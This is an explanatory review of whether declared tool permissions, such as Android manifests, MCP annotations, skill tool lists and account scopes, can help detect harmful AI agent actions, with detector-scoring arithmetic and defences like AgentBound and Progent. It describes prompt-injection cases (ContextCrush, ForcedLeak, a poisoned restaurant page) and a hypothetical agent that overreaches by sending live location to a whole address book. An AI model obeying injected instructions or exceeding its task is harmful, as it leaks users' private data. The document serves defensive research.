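# Declared tool permissions as signals for detecting harmful AI agent actions

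## What a declared permission is, and how a detector is scored

A declared permission is an advance statement of a resource that software may use or an effect that it may have. Phone apps, for example, declare that they may read the user's location or send text messages. The tools of AI agents now come with declarations too. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, run a command or pay a bill. A tool call is a single use of a tool, together with the details that the agent fills in. Declarations take little effort to read and are available before the agent acts, so they are an attractive basis for a safety check if they help distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

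A request to an AI agent is harmful, in this context, if carrying it out would injure the user or somebody else. A parent setting up a child's phone may ask the phone's agent to "send my location to this number" so that the family can find the child after school. A stalker who has a partner's phone for two minutes may type the same words. In both cases the agent needs one permission to read the phone's position and another to send a text message. The two requests are a matched pair, meaning a harmful and a benign case that need the same permissions. They differ in who is typing and why, but neither fact appears in the permission set, which is the full list of permissions that a request involves.

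### The Android model

Android, Google's phone operating system, enforces app permissions, and researchers have long studied its permission system. Each app's package contains a manifest file, where developers list the permissions the app may use. The manifest also contains the app's package name and hardware requirements, as *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) explains. For the location request, the two entries would be ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION and SEND_SMS.

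Android sorts permissions into levels by the harm they could do (Android Developers, *Permissions on Android*). Normal permissions are those Android classes as very low risk, and the system grants them at installation without asking the user. Dangerous permissions give access to private data or powerful actions, such as location, contacts, the camera and text messages, and the user has to agree to them. The system grants a signature permission only to an app signed with the same certificate as the app or operating system that defines the permission. The user turns on a few special permissions, such as drawing over other apps, in the system settings.

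Internet access is a normal permission, so an app that the user has allowed to read the phone's location can send that location to a server without asking again.

Android used to show users an app's list of permissions during installation, and they had to accept it or cancel. In *Android Malware Detection using Feature Ranking of Permissions*, Saleem, Mišić and Mišić (2022) call this choice probably the weakest link in Android's security. Since Android 6.0, an app has had to request dangerous permissions while it runs, through an approval prompt, which is a message that asks a person to allow or deny an action before it happens. Android advises developers to ask as late as possible, for instance when the user presses the button to send an audio message and the app needs the microphone. Asking while the app runs gives the user some context for the decision. The system normally doesn't ask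 again for later uses unless the user allowed the permission only once. Users can also withdraw a dangerous permission later, even from preinstalled apps, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*. To reduce the number of prompts, the system groups related permissions, such as those for sending and receiving text messages, into one prompt.

The developer writes the manifest. The app store, the user and the operating system read it, and the operating system enforces it. The Android Open Source Project requires device makers to enforce every permission and forbids them to omit, alter or ignore any. An app without SEND_SMS cannot send a text message by itself, so the manifest sets an upper limit on the restricted things an app can do. It is a less exact guide to what the app does in practice. A developer who includes a third-party library also takes on the library's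 permissions, which is one way over-privilege arises. Over-privilege means holding or using more permissions than a task needs. An app can also offer many functions, such as taking photos, without declaring any permission.

### Annotations on MCP tools

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the application that connects an agent to them. When the client requests the list of tools, the server returns a name and a description of the expected arguments for each one. The server's author may add annotations, optional fields in which a tool's behaviour is set out in advance. Model Context Protocol (2026) dates the current revision of the standard to 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol schema for that revision has a display title and four yes-or-no annotations:

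| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does; if false, its domain is closed, like that of a memory tool | true |

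The destructive and idempotent annotations are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. If an author leaves a tool's annotations empty, a client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

The annotations are coarse when applied to the location request. A tool that looks up the phone's position changes nothing, so its author can truthfully mark it as read-only, and a client that trusts the server may then skip the approval prompt. A tool that sends a text message is not read-only, makes additive rather than destructive changes, and interacts with the outside world. The four fields describe only the kind of effect a tool has and cannot name the resource involved, such as location or messages, as an Android manifest does.

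The server's author writes the annotations, and the client reads them, mostly to decide whether to show an approval prompt. Nothing enforces them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol acknowledged in a March 2026 blog post that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. When the idea was first discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, said the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but he did not see what a client should do with a flag it could not trust. As a compromise, the protocol defines every annotation as a hint, which clients should treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. For a guarantee, such as that a tool cannot send data out, the maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment.

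The same post listed five open proposals for further annotations, including a draft from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. The July schema still has only the original four. Many servers ship without any annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

### A skill's list of allowed tools

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Its main file, SKILL.md, opens with a short block of labelled fields, including allowed-tools, which resembles a permission list. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, defines this field as an optional list of tools "that are pre-approved to run". The example entry covers all git commands, all commands for the data tool jq, and reading files. The field is experimental, and support varies between agents. In December 2025, Willison (2025) found the whole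 standard "quite heavily under-specified".

Unlike an Android manifest, which limits an app to the permissions it lists, a skill's tool list waives approval prompts without restricting the skill to those tools. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that when a user or the agent invokes a skill in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the agent may use the listed tools without an approval prompt until the user sends the next message. It can still call every other tool, subject to the user's existing permission settings. A longer list therefore means fewer approval prompts, and an empty list doesn't limit the skill. Claude Code applies the field even in a non-interactive run inside a folder that the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic tells users to review the field before they run the agent on somebody else's code, since a skill can grant itself broad access. A separate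 field, disallowed-tools, removes tools while the skill is active, but the skill's author also writes that field.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as one of enforcement. An Android app cannot use what it has not requested, while a skill can reach far more than it lists because it runs inside the agent's existing session, with access to the same files, network and credentials. The permission vocabulary is also limited, with no term for access to credentials. Even an accurate list rules out little once it includes the shell, the command line through which a script can do almost anything the user could. The skill's author writes the list, the agent's software treats it as an instruction to stop asking for permission, and nothing compares it with the scripts in the skill's folder.

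### Access scopes on a connected account

Agents that work on a user's mail, calendar or documents usually reach them through access scopes. A scope is a named permission to use part of an account, such as read-only access to a calendar. The company that runs the account defines the scopes, the developer of the connecting app chooses which to request, and the user grants or refuses them on a consent screen. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* gives the example of a productivity app that requests both mail and calendar. A user who wants it only for the calendar can tick that box and leave the other empty. The app must then check which scopes it received. If an app requests only one such scope and no sign-in details (name, email address or profile photo), the user can only accept or refuse the whole request. Business apps that an organisation has marked as trusted are also exempt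 from the item-by-item choice.

Google issues an access token, a digital key tied to the scopes the user granted, and its servers refuse calls that fall outside those scopes. Some scopes also require a check on the developer. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists those for reading Gmail messages and for general access to Drive files, among others. Under Google's *Restricted scope verification*, an app that handles data from these scopes through a server must undergo a yearly security assessment by an outside assessor.

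Scopes are the form of agent declaration closest to Android's permissions, because a company other than the tool's author enforces them. Like an Android permission, a scope can cover both harmless and harmful uses. A scope for reading mail allows an agent to summarize this morning's messages or to search for password-reset links, and one grant can cover thousands of tool calls.

### What a detector judges, and where the harm comes from

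A detector is any rule, program or person that flags a case as harmful or lets it pass. The kind of case differs between published results, and a good score on one kind does not imply a good score on another.

An app store or a company can judge a tool before installation from its code, description and declared permissions, but there is no user or task yet. Android malware research is mostly done at this level, with each app labelled as malware or benign. The label needs care because a tool can be dangerous without malicious intent. Pandey and colleagues score a skill's threat (evidence of malicious intent) separately from its risk (how severe the exposure would be if someone misused what the skill can reach).

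A detector can also judge the user's request, using its wording and the permissions of all the tools it would involve. Considering these permissions together matters because, as the MCP maintainers note, whether a tool for searching email is harmful depends partly on what else the agent can do in the same session.

Finally, a detector can judge a single tool call just before the agent makes it. A messaging tool's declared permissions are the same for every call, but the phone number and message text vary, and a detector at this level can read both.

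Harm can enter in four ways, and they do not all show at the same level:

- A malicious user asks for something injurious, as the stalker does. The tool is honest and so is the agent's execution, so the request is the first place where anything could look wrong.
- Injected text misleads the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the agent obeys it as if the user had written it. The MCP maintainers cite a demonstration in which the instruction sat in the description of a calendar event and the agent also had a tool for running code. The user's request in such a case is innocent, and the harm first shows in a tool call.
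- A malicious tool does something other than its description promises, for instance a weather tool that forwards the user's position to a stranger. A check before installation has a chance to catch it.
- The agent overreaches. Asked to let one friend know that the user is running late, it sends the user's live location to the whole address book. Nobody intended harm, and only the tool call departs from what the user wanted.

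### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector flags every request that needs both location and messaging permissions, and we test it on 1,000 requests that we already know to be harmful or harmless. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells show true positives (80), false negatives (20), false positives (90) and true negatives (810), the same four counts that Saleem and colleagues use for apps. The usual measures are calculated from them.

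The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 of 170, or about 47%. More than half of the alarms here are false, even though the detector flags only one benign case in ten.

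Precision depends on the other three quantities. With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)),

so it falls as harmful cases become rarer, even if the detector itself stays the same. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is a poor guide when most cases are benign. It is 89% here, and a detector that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

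Many detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off. These detectors are often summarized by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The invented detector has only two scores, flagged and passed. The probability that it flags a random harmful request and passes a random benign one is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The probability that the two tie is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUC can still have low precision in daily use.

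The parent's request and the stalker's request declare the same permissions, so a detector that sees only permissions must give them the same score. On a test set made up entirely of such pairs, any such detector would have a detection rate equal to its false-positive rate and an AUC of exactly 0.5. Real requests are a mixture, though, and harmful ones may tend to involve different permissions from benign ones. How useful a declaration is depends on that mixture and on whether the declaration is true.

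One view is that permissions are a useful warning sign, because harmful software and harmful requests involve certain permissions, or combinations of them, more often than benign ones do. A more sceptical view is that permissions can help to limit damage but cannot reveal intent, because they show what a tool can do and not what somebody will use it for. An intermediate view is that a permission is informative only when compared with the stated purpose. For example, access to text messages is ordinary in a messaging app but odd in a torch app.

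## The view that permissions are a useful warning sign

A checker can screen a whole app store by reading each app's manifest, a short file that lists the app's permissions, without the source code or a test device. Android enforces this list, so malware that makes money by texting premium-rate numbers has to request permission to send texts, and anyone who opens the manifest can see that request.

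The view rests on evidence that malicious software requests some permissions more often than benign software does. Peng, Gates and colleagues (2012), in *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, found that about 60% of their 378 malware samples requested permission to read text messages, compared with 2.3% of the apps in Google's store in February 2011. They suggest this is because some of the malware tried to intercept the messages banks send to confirm a customer's identity.

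### Kirin's rules on combinations

*On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) presented Kirin, one of the earliest permission checkers for Android. Kirin reads an app's manifest during installation and compares it with nine fixed rules. If the app breaks a rule, the installer can refuse it or warn the user.

The three researchers derived the rules from an analysis of the phone, not from a collection of malware. They listed what was worth protecting, such as the microphone, the location and the text messages, and asked how an app could abuse each of these. Then they worked out which permissions the abuse would need and wrote a rule against holding all of them together. Two of the rules are:

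- An app must not have ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION, INTERNET and RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED.
- An app must not have READ_PHONE_STATE, RECORD_AUDIO and INTERNET.

The first rule describes a hidden tracker, which has to find the phone's position, send it to somebody and start without the owner opening the app. The second describes an eavesdropper, which has to detect when a call begins, record it and send the recording to somebody. Many harmless apps hold one or two of the permissions in either rule, but far fewer hold all three.

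Enck and his co-authors tested Kirin's rules on 311 of the most popular apps in the official store. The rules flagged ten. Five had functions dangerous enough to call for extreme caution. The other five, judging by their descriptions, had a reasonable need for their permissions, so false alarms affected about 1.6% of the apps. The test could not produce a detection rate because it included no known malware.

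Peng and colleagues later found that Kirin caught close to 39% of the malware in their data at a false-positive rate of 4%, so a malicious app was about ten times as likely as a store app to break one of its rules. If 1% of all apps were malicious, about 9% of the apps it flagged would be malicious. That is far too low for blocking apps automatically, but the flagged apps would give a human analyst a much better place to start than a random sample.

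The rules covered less of the malware in a later collection. In 2019, Olukoya, Mackenzie and Omoronyia reported in *Permission-based Risk Signals for App Behaviour Characterization in Android Apps* that the permissions Kirin considers were relevant to only 19% of their malware. They blame the practice of defining risky permissions from a particular dataset. This explanation doesn't fit Kirin well, since its rules came from an analysis of threats. The coverage is more likely low because the nine rules address only the abuses their writers thought of.

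### Scores based on rarity

A checker can compare each app with the rest of the store instead of using a fixed list of suspicious combinations. Sarma, Li and colleagues (2012) did this in *Android permissions* with 158,062 store apps and 121 malicious ones. They treated a request for a critical permission as a sign of risk if few apps in the same category requested it. For example, access to contacts would be a normal request for a messaging app but an unusual one for a wallpaper app. They also looked for rare pairs of critical permissions.

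Several of the same researchers then worked with Peng on a continuous score. The simplest version uses only the share of store apps that request each permission, written θ. It treats the permissions as independent and estimates how probable the app's whole permission set is:

p(app) = the product, over all permissions, of θ if the app requests the permission and 1 − θ if it does not

risk score = −ln p(app)

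An unusual permission set has a low probability, so it gets a high score. If 2% of apps request a permission, adding it to an app raises the score by ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. If 40% request it, adding it raises the score by only 0.4.

Peng and colleagues wanted the score to fall whenever a developer removed a permission, so that developers would have a reason to request fewer. The formula guarantees this for any permission that fewer than half of all apps request. Internet access was the only exception, and leaving it out of the calculation solves the problem.

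However, a permission can be rare because hardly anyone, attackers included, has a use for it. A malware author can also lower the score by dropping rare permissions that the attack does not need. Peng and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to 26 permissions that they considered critical. They calculated the score roughly as if only a third as many apps requested nine of these, including location, contacts and text messages, and about half as many requested the other 17. An attacker can still drop unnecessary permissions, but any critical ones that the attack depends on now raise the score more.

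To test the scores, they removed near-identical apps by the same developer, which left 71,331 apps from the 2011 store. They fitted each model on nine-tenths of these and used it to rank the remaining tenth together with the malware, repeating this ten times. Every model reached an AUC above 0.94 and did clearly better than the rarity signals of Sarma and colleagues.

The most elaborate model, which sorted apps into hidden groups, improved the AUC by only about 0.01. It also gave low scores to some apps with many permissions. Peng and colleagues recommended the simpler weighted score, which a user could see as a percentile, such as "among the riskiest 1% of apps". They advised refitting it regularly because the permissions apps requested had changed between 2011 and 2012.

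These results don't show whether comparing apps within a category helps, because the malware samples had no category labels. Olukoya and colleagues found categories for some of their malware by matching package names with apps in the store. They flagged an app if it requested a sensitive permission that fewer than 20% of apps in its category requested. This rule correctly classified at least 60% of the malicious apps and at least 60% of the benign ones. If both rates were 60%, a flag would multiply the odds that an app is malware by only 1.5.

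Olukoya and colleagues also report a precision of 97.6% for their complete set of risk ratings. But more than three-quarters of the 43,580 apps in their collection were malware, so a checker that flagged every app would have reached 77%. The ratings' precision would be far lower in a real store, where malware is much rarer.

### Weighing both sides with a likelihood ratio

A rarity score measures only how unusual a permission is among ordinary apps. With enough known malware, a checker can also take into account how often malicious apps request it. The ratio of the two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, and the score adds up its logarithms:

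score = the sum, over the requested permissions, of ln [P(permission | malicious) / P(permission | benign)]

P(permission | malicious) is the share of malicious apps that request the permission, and P(permission | benign) is the share of benign apps that do. A positive term is evidence that the app is malicious, and a negative term is evidence that it is benign. The following numbers are invented.

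| Permission | Malicious apps | Benign apps | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send text messages | 40% | 4% | 10 | 2.30 |
| Precise location | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Internet | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.18 |

An app that requests all three permissions scores 2.89, which corresponds to a combined ratio of 10 × 1.5 × 1.2, or 18. If 1% of apps are malicious, the odds before the check are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. An app that requests only location and internet access scores 0.59, and its probability of being malicious is just under 2%. Nearly all of the increase in probability comes from the text-message permission. A fuller version of the score also has a term for each permission the app does not request.

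In the real data of Peng and colleagues, permission to read text messages has a ratio of about 26 and would add 3.2 to the score. Their models did not use this ratio, because they trained them on store apps alone and used the hand-picked list of critical permissions in place of the missing malware figures. An advantage of this approach is that it needs no examples of the next attack.

Adding the logarithms assumes that permissions are independent among malicious apps and among benign ones. Apps that send text messages often receive them too, so the sum may count similar evidence twice and exaggerate the probability. The sum can still rank apps well. Peng and colleagues considered independence unrealistic, but the models that dropped the assumption ranked malware only slightly better. Classifiers trained on labelled malware also learn which combinations of permissions matter.

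### The lethal trifecta in an agent's session

The best-known combination rule for agents is the "lethal trifecta", named by the software developer Simon Willison. Under this rule, a session (one run of an agent with all its connected tools) is open to data theft if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain that a single prompt injection can then make the agent read the data and send it out.

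Suppose a user asks an agent to choose a restaurant near home and text the details to a friend. The agent opens a restaurant's web page, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to text the user's home address to another number. The agent looks up the address and sends it. Each tool works exactly as described, and the theft is possible only because the agent can read web pages, look up the user's address and send texts.

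This is the same reasoning as Kirin's rule against hidden trackers, but an Android developer declares an app's permissions in one manifest, whereas the user of an agent often combines tools from several servers. The dangerous combination may therefore not appear in any single server's declarations, so a checker has to examine the whole session. Tools that run arbitrary code need particular care. The maintainers think a single injected instruction could make any agent with unrestricted shell access leak data.

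Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes two attacks that illustrate the rule. It draws on a 2026 whitepaper by Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. In one attack, called ContextCrush, a developer asks a coding agent for help and the agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library. Hidden instructions direct the agent to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. The agent's tools clearly give it untrusted input, access to sensitive data and an outward channel.

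The combination is harder to recognise in the other attack, ForcedLeak. The attacker submits a web form containing instructions that end up in a customer record in Salesforce, a system for managing sales contacts. When an employee asks the company's agent to process the record, the agent follows the instructions, looks up sensitive records and leaks them in the web address of an image. A checker that counted customer records as trusted and looked only for tools that send messages would miss two of the three capabilities.

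A stricter version of the rule tracks what the agent has done as well as what it could do. The maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed labelling each tool by whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out. Once the agent has read untrusted content, its software treats the session as tainted and either blocks any action that could leak data or asks the user first. In the restaurant example, the software would stop the agent before it texted the home address to the attacker. It would also stop the harmless message to the friend, because the agent has read the web page in both cases.

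The four existing MCP annotations supply only part of this information. The open-world annotation can help a client detect that a session mixes tools for closed data stores with tools for outside communication. None of the four marks data as private. Several open proposals for new annotations would help fill such gaps.

### Annotations in approval prompts and policy engines

In the maintainers' example of an approval prompt, a user asks an agent to clean up old files. The agent chooses a deletion tool, and the client lists the files and asks the user for approval before deleting anything. The open-world annotation is also useful after a call, because it signals that the client should check the tool's output for untrusted content.

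Annotations can also feed a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each action. The maintainers give two example rules: one forbids using destructive tools without approval, and the other blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. The second resembles the trifecta rule but is stricter, because it applies even if the agent has read nothing untrusted.

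A policy engine can treat an annotation as one piece of evidence among several. The maintainers argue that annotations need not be perfectly trustworthy if the engine checks them against other signals. An organisation can give more weight to annotations from servers it runs than to those from a server found on the internet. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

Much of this is still a proposal. According to the maintainers, no MCP client lets users filter tools by their annotations or shows the annotations in approval prompts. The closest equivalent in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find approval prompts disruptive and rely on sandboxing. Large organisations want more annotations than the standard offers.

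### Risky combinations in ordinary toolsets

One objection is that useful agents need these combinations of permissions. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages, some of them from strangers, and send replies. Noma's figures support this. Its researchers analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills, and found that half of the servers that could communicate externally also took untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. Noma is a vendor with an interest in showing that risk is widespread, but a high count also weakens the case for treating the combination as a warning sign.

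A rule that flags every outward-communicating server with the full combination would flag half of them. Even if every server involved in a theft fell into that half, a flag would only about double the odds that a server was involved in one. By contrast, breaking one of Kirin's rules raised the odds of malware about tenfold. Flagging whole sessions would probably be less informative still, because a user who connects several servers may complete a combination that no single server has.

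Android had the same problem. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Felt and others in which 93% of free apps and 82% of paid apps asked for at least one dangerous permission. Felt's group expected warnings about apps with access to both personal information and the internet to fail, because almost all apps with access to personal information also had internet access. Kirin limited false alarms by requiring a further condition, such as the app starting when the phone boots. Rules for agents may need similar conditions. A likelihood-ratio score helps reveal the problem because it gives zero weight to a combination that is equally common in harmful and benign sessions.

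A supporter can reply that wrongly flagging an app as malicious may still fairly warn users of the risks it exposes them to. Peng and colleagues examined an app that displayed incoming text messages over pictures of Justin Bieber, one of more than a thousand near-identical apps by the same developer. Its functions and advertising networks explained most of the 17 permissions it requested, and its code did nothing obviously malicious. But the app held an unused permission to intercept outgoing calls. Under the rules of the time, a later version could have started using it without warning the user again.

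Whether a flag is useful also depends on the response to it. Blocking half of all useful servers would be unacceptable, but scanning them more closely might be acceptable. Noma recommends basing the level of human approval on what an agent can do. An agent that can run arbitrary code would need a person's consent for almost everything outside a narrow routine, while a read-only agent could work more freely.

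Data from Olukoya and colleagues give some support to that last suggestion. In their collection, 98% of malicious apps requested sensitive permissions, but so did 84% of benign ones, so a request was weak evidence of malware. The absence of such requests was much stronger evidence. It occurred in 1.8% of malicious apps and 16% of benign ones, which cut the odds of malware to about a ninth. A client could likewise ask fewer questions about a toolset that only reads from a closed domain, provided the annotations are true.

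## The view that permissions show what a tool can do, not what it is used for

Even an accurate declaration of permissions leaves out most of what makes a request harmful. A parent and a stalker who each ask an agent to text a phone's location to a number need the same two permissions. The harm depends on who receives the message, what it contains and what the sender intends, and permissions don't record any of these. People who hold this view accept that permissions describe what a tool can do, but doubt that this helps anyone infer what the tool is being used for.

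Permission to read email covers both summarizing messages and extracting password-reset links. Shi, Du and colleagues argue in *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, that which of these an agent does depends on the text it reads while working. Whoever grants the permission therefore can't know in advance how the agent will use it.

They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. If such a program existed, one could build an agent that simulates an arbitrary computation and deletes the system's files only if the computation finishes. One could then use the program to determine whether any given computation finishes, which is known to be impossible in general. The proof gives the sceptical view little support, because it concerns predictions about all possible agents, and a system can refuse the deletion when the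 agent attempts it without having predicted the attempt. The email example is a better argument for the view, because both uses stay within the permission.

Security apps on phones have similarly ambiguous permissions. *Security Apps under the Looking Glass* (2020) counted 35 dangerous permissions among 100 Android security apps, and most of those permissions supported a legitimate security feature. The apps' most requested normal permission was to start when the phone boots, since they have to keep running after a restart. A security app that helps its owner find a lost phone would also need location and internet access, so it would break Kirin's rule against hidden trackers, as a stalking app would.

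### A ceiling for detectors that see only permissions

The argument has an exact form. Let H(s) be the share of harmful requests that have the permission set s, and B(s) the share of benign requests that have it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ × the sum, over all permission sets s, of |H(s) − B(s)|.

It is 0 if harmful and benign requests involve the same sets equally often, and 1 if they have no set in common. For any detector that sees only the permission set, with detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

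*d* − *f* ≤ TV.

To see why, suppose the detector flags set s with probability g(s), which is 0 or 1 for a fixed rule. Its detection rate is the sum of H(s) × g(s), and its false-positive rate is the sum of B(s) × g(s), so the gap between them is the sum of [H(s) − B(s)] × g(s). The gap is largest when the detector always flags the sets that are more common among harmful requests and never flags the others, which makes it equal to the sum of the positive differences. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the sum of the positive ones is half the total absolute difference, which is the total variation distance.

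Here is an invented example with three permission sets:

| Permission set | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and send | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Read only | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Pay | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The distance is half of 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05, or 0.15. A detector reaches this ceiling by flagging "read and send" and "pay", which catches 70% of harmful requests but also flags 55% of benign ones. If 1% of all requests are harmful, about 1.3% of flagged requests are harmful. The best possible AUC is about 0.59. More training data or a better model would not raise the ceiling.

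The ceiling limits the gap between the two rates, not their ratio. A rule that flags only "pay" catches just 10% of the harmful requests, but a flag from it doubles the odds that a request is harmful. A rare permission set can therefore be strong evidence when it occurs, even if the overall ceiling is low.

### When the premise fails

Permissions put a low ceiling on detection only if harmful and benign requests use similar permission sets. Early Android malware differed from ordinary apps in the permissions it requested. In Peng and colleagues' data, malicious apps requested permission to read text messages far more often than store apps did. A rule that flagged this one permission would have had a true positive rate about 0.58 higher than its false positive rate, so the distance between the two distributions of permission sets was at least that large.

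The distance may be smaller for agents. A malicious app had to request every permission its attack needed, and some of those were rare. An injected instruction uses permissions that the user has already granted for ordinary work, and so does a malicious user. Only data on real requests can establish the distance.

Sceptics also point to how common sensitive permissions are. Felt, Greenwood and Wagner found in *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (2011) that most Android apps asked for at least one dangerous permission, including 93% of free apps. If nearly all of those free apps were benign, a warning about "a dangerous permission" could have raised the odds of malware by a factor of at most about 1.08 (1/0.93), even if every malicious app had triggered it, so users learned almost nothing from it. The finding counts against a crude warning rather than against permission sets as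 a whole, because a more specific rule about text messages worked far better on malware from the same period.

The permissions that benign apps request also change over time. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) followed the store for 20 months and found that about 25,000 apps requested additional dangerous permissions every three months. Free apps and very popular apps were the most likely to request more. Growing permission lists were therefore common in widely used software.

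Agent tools now resemble those early apps in this respect. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) examined 296 of the most popular MCP servers and found that 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed to read environment variables (settings that often hold access keys), and 74.1% needed to read files. Learning only that such a server needs network access could therefore raise the estimated odds of harm by a factor of at most about 1.2.

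More specific declarations would raise the ceiling. Suppose "read and send" in the invented example had two versions, one for saved contacts and one for new recipients. If the harmful share of 0.60 split into 0.10 for contacts and 0.50 for new recipients, and the benign share of 0.50 split into 0.40 and 0.10, the distance would rise from 0.15 to 0.45. The extra information is about the recipient, on which the sceptics say much of the harm depends.

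### Permissions as limits

Holders of this view want systems to keep permissions and enforce them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which software enforces. They argue that if an annotation is useful only when it is true, it should be a contract and belongs in the software that authorises or runs the tool.

Limiting what a tool can do doesn't require anyone to guess intent. A weather tool that can contact only its weather service cannot send the user's location to any other server, even if its author is malicious or an attacker has tampered with the code. The right measures of a limit are how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it still allows.

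#### AgentBound's manifests for MCP servers

AgentBound adapts the Android manifest to MCP servers, which often run with the same privileges as the user's own programs. The server's author lists the capabilities the server needs from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, running system commands or contacting the network. Before the server starts, the user narrows each capability to a specific permission, such as read-only access to one folder or contact with one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a closed environment that blocks anything the user has not permitted.

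Permission to use the network is a weak warning sign because most servers need it, but it becomes a useful limit when it specifies the allowed address. In one test, a malicious Google Maps server secretly replaced Google's address with the attacker's, and the container blocked the connection. The container also stopped a server from stealing the keys to other machines, because the server could not read the file that held them.

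Bühler and colleagues report that AgentBound prevented nine attacks but failed to stop five other malicious or vulnerable servers. It added an average of only 0.6 milliseconds to file and network operations on a Mac. However, the team wrote or checked the manifests by hand for these tests, and a tester approved the concrete permissions. Ordinary users might approve broader ones.

Few servers have such manifests yet, so the team also had a language model write them from the servers' source code. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 developers, 17 of whom accepted the manifest as correct. The researchers had sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, but about three-quarters did not reply. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 of the generated manifests matched ones the researchers wrote themselves. Most of the errors were missing capabilities. When a manifest is used to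 limit a server, a missing capability breaks a legitimate function, whereas an unnecessary one leaves room for abuse.

#### Progent's rules on tool calls

A server's manifest stays the same from one task to the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead sets limits for each task, using rules that cover both the tool and the details of the call. A rule might allow the agent to send a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

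In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The limits change as the agent works:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a first policy, which allows the agent only to search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting. These expand the policy, so they need approval.
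3. The agent learns that the Slack account is called "alice". The model restricts posting to that account. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then finishes the summary.

A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, decides whether a policy update expands what is allowed. An update counts as a narrowing only if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. A deceived language model can therefore propose a dangerous rule but cannot put it into effect without approval.

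Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically. Human review of the policies reduced the AgentDojo rate to zero, and only 6% of updates required approval. With Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without protection, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

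The first policy produced most of the reduction in successful attacks on AgentDojo, lowering their rate to 2.5% without any later updates. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the agent began, let more attacks through and prevented more legitimate work. It could not allow a tool for one recipient and block it for another.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policy rules, and that malicious text in a tool's results may lead the system to loosen those rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone rejects the looser rules. A user who approves every change keeps the protection of a well-written first policy but loses the guarantee.

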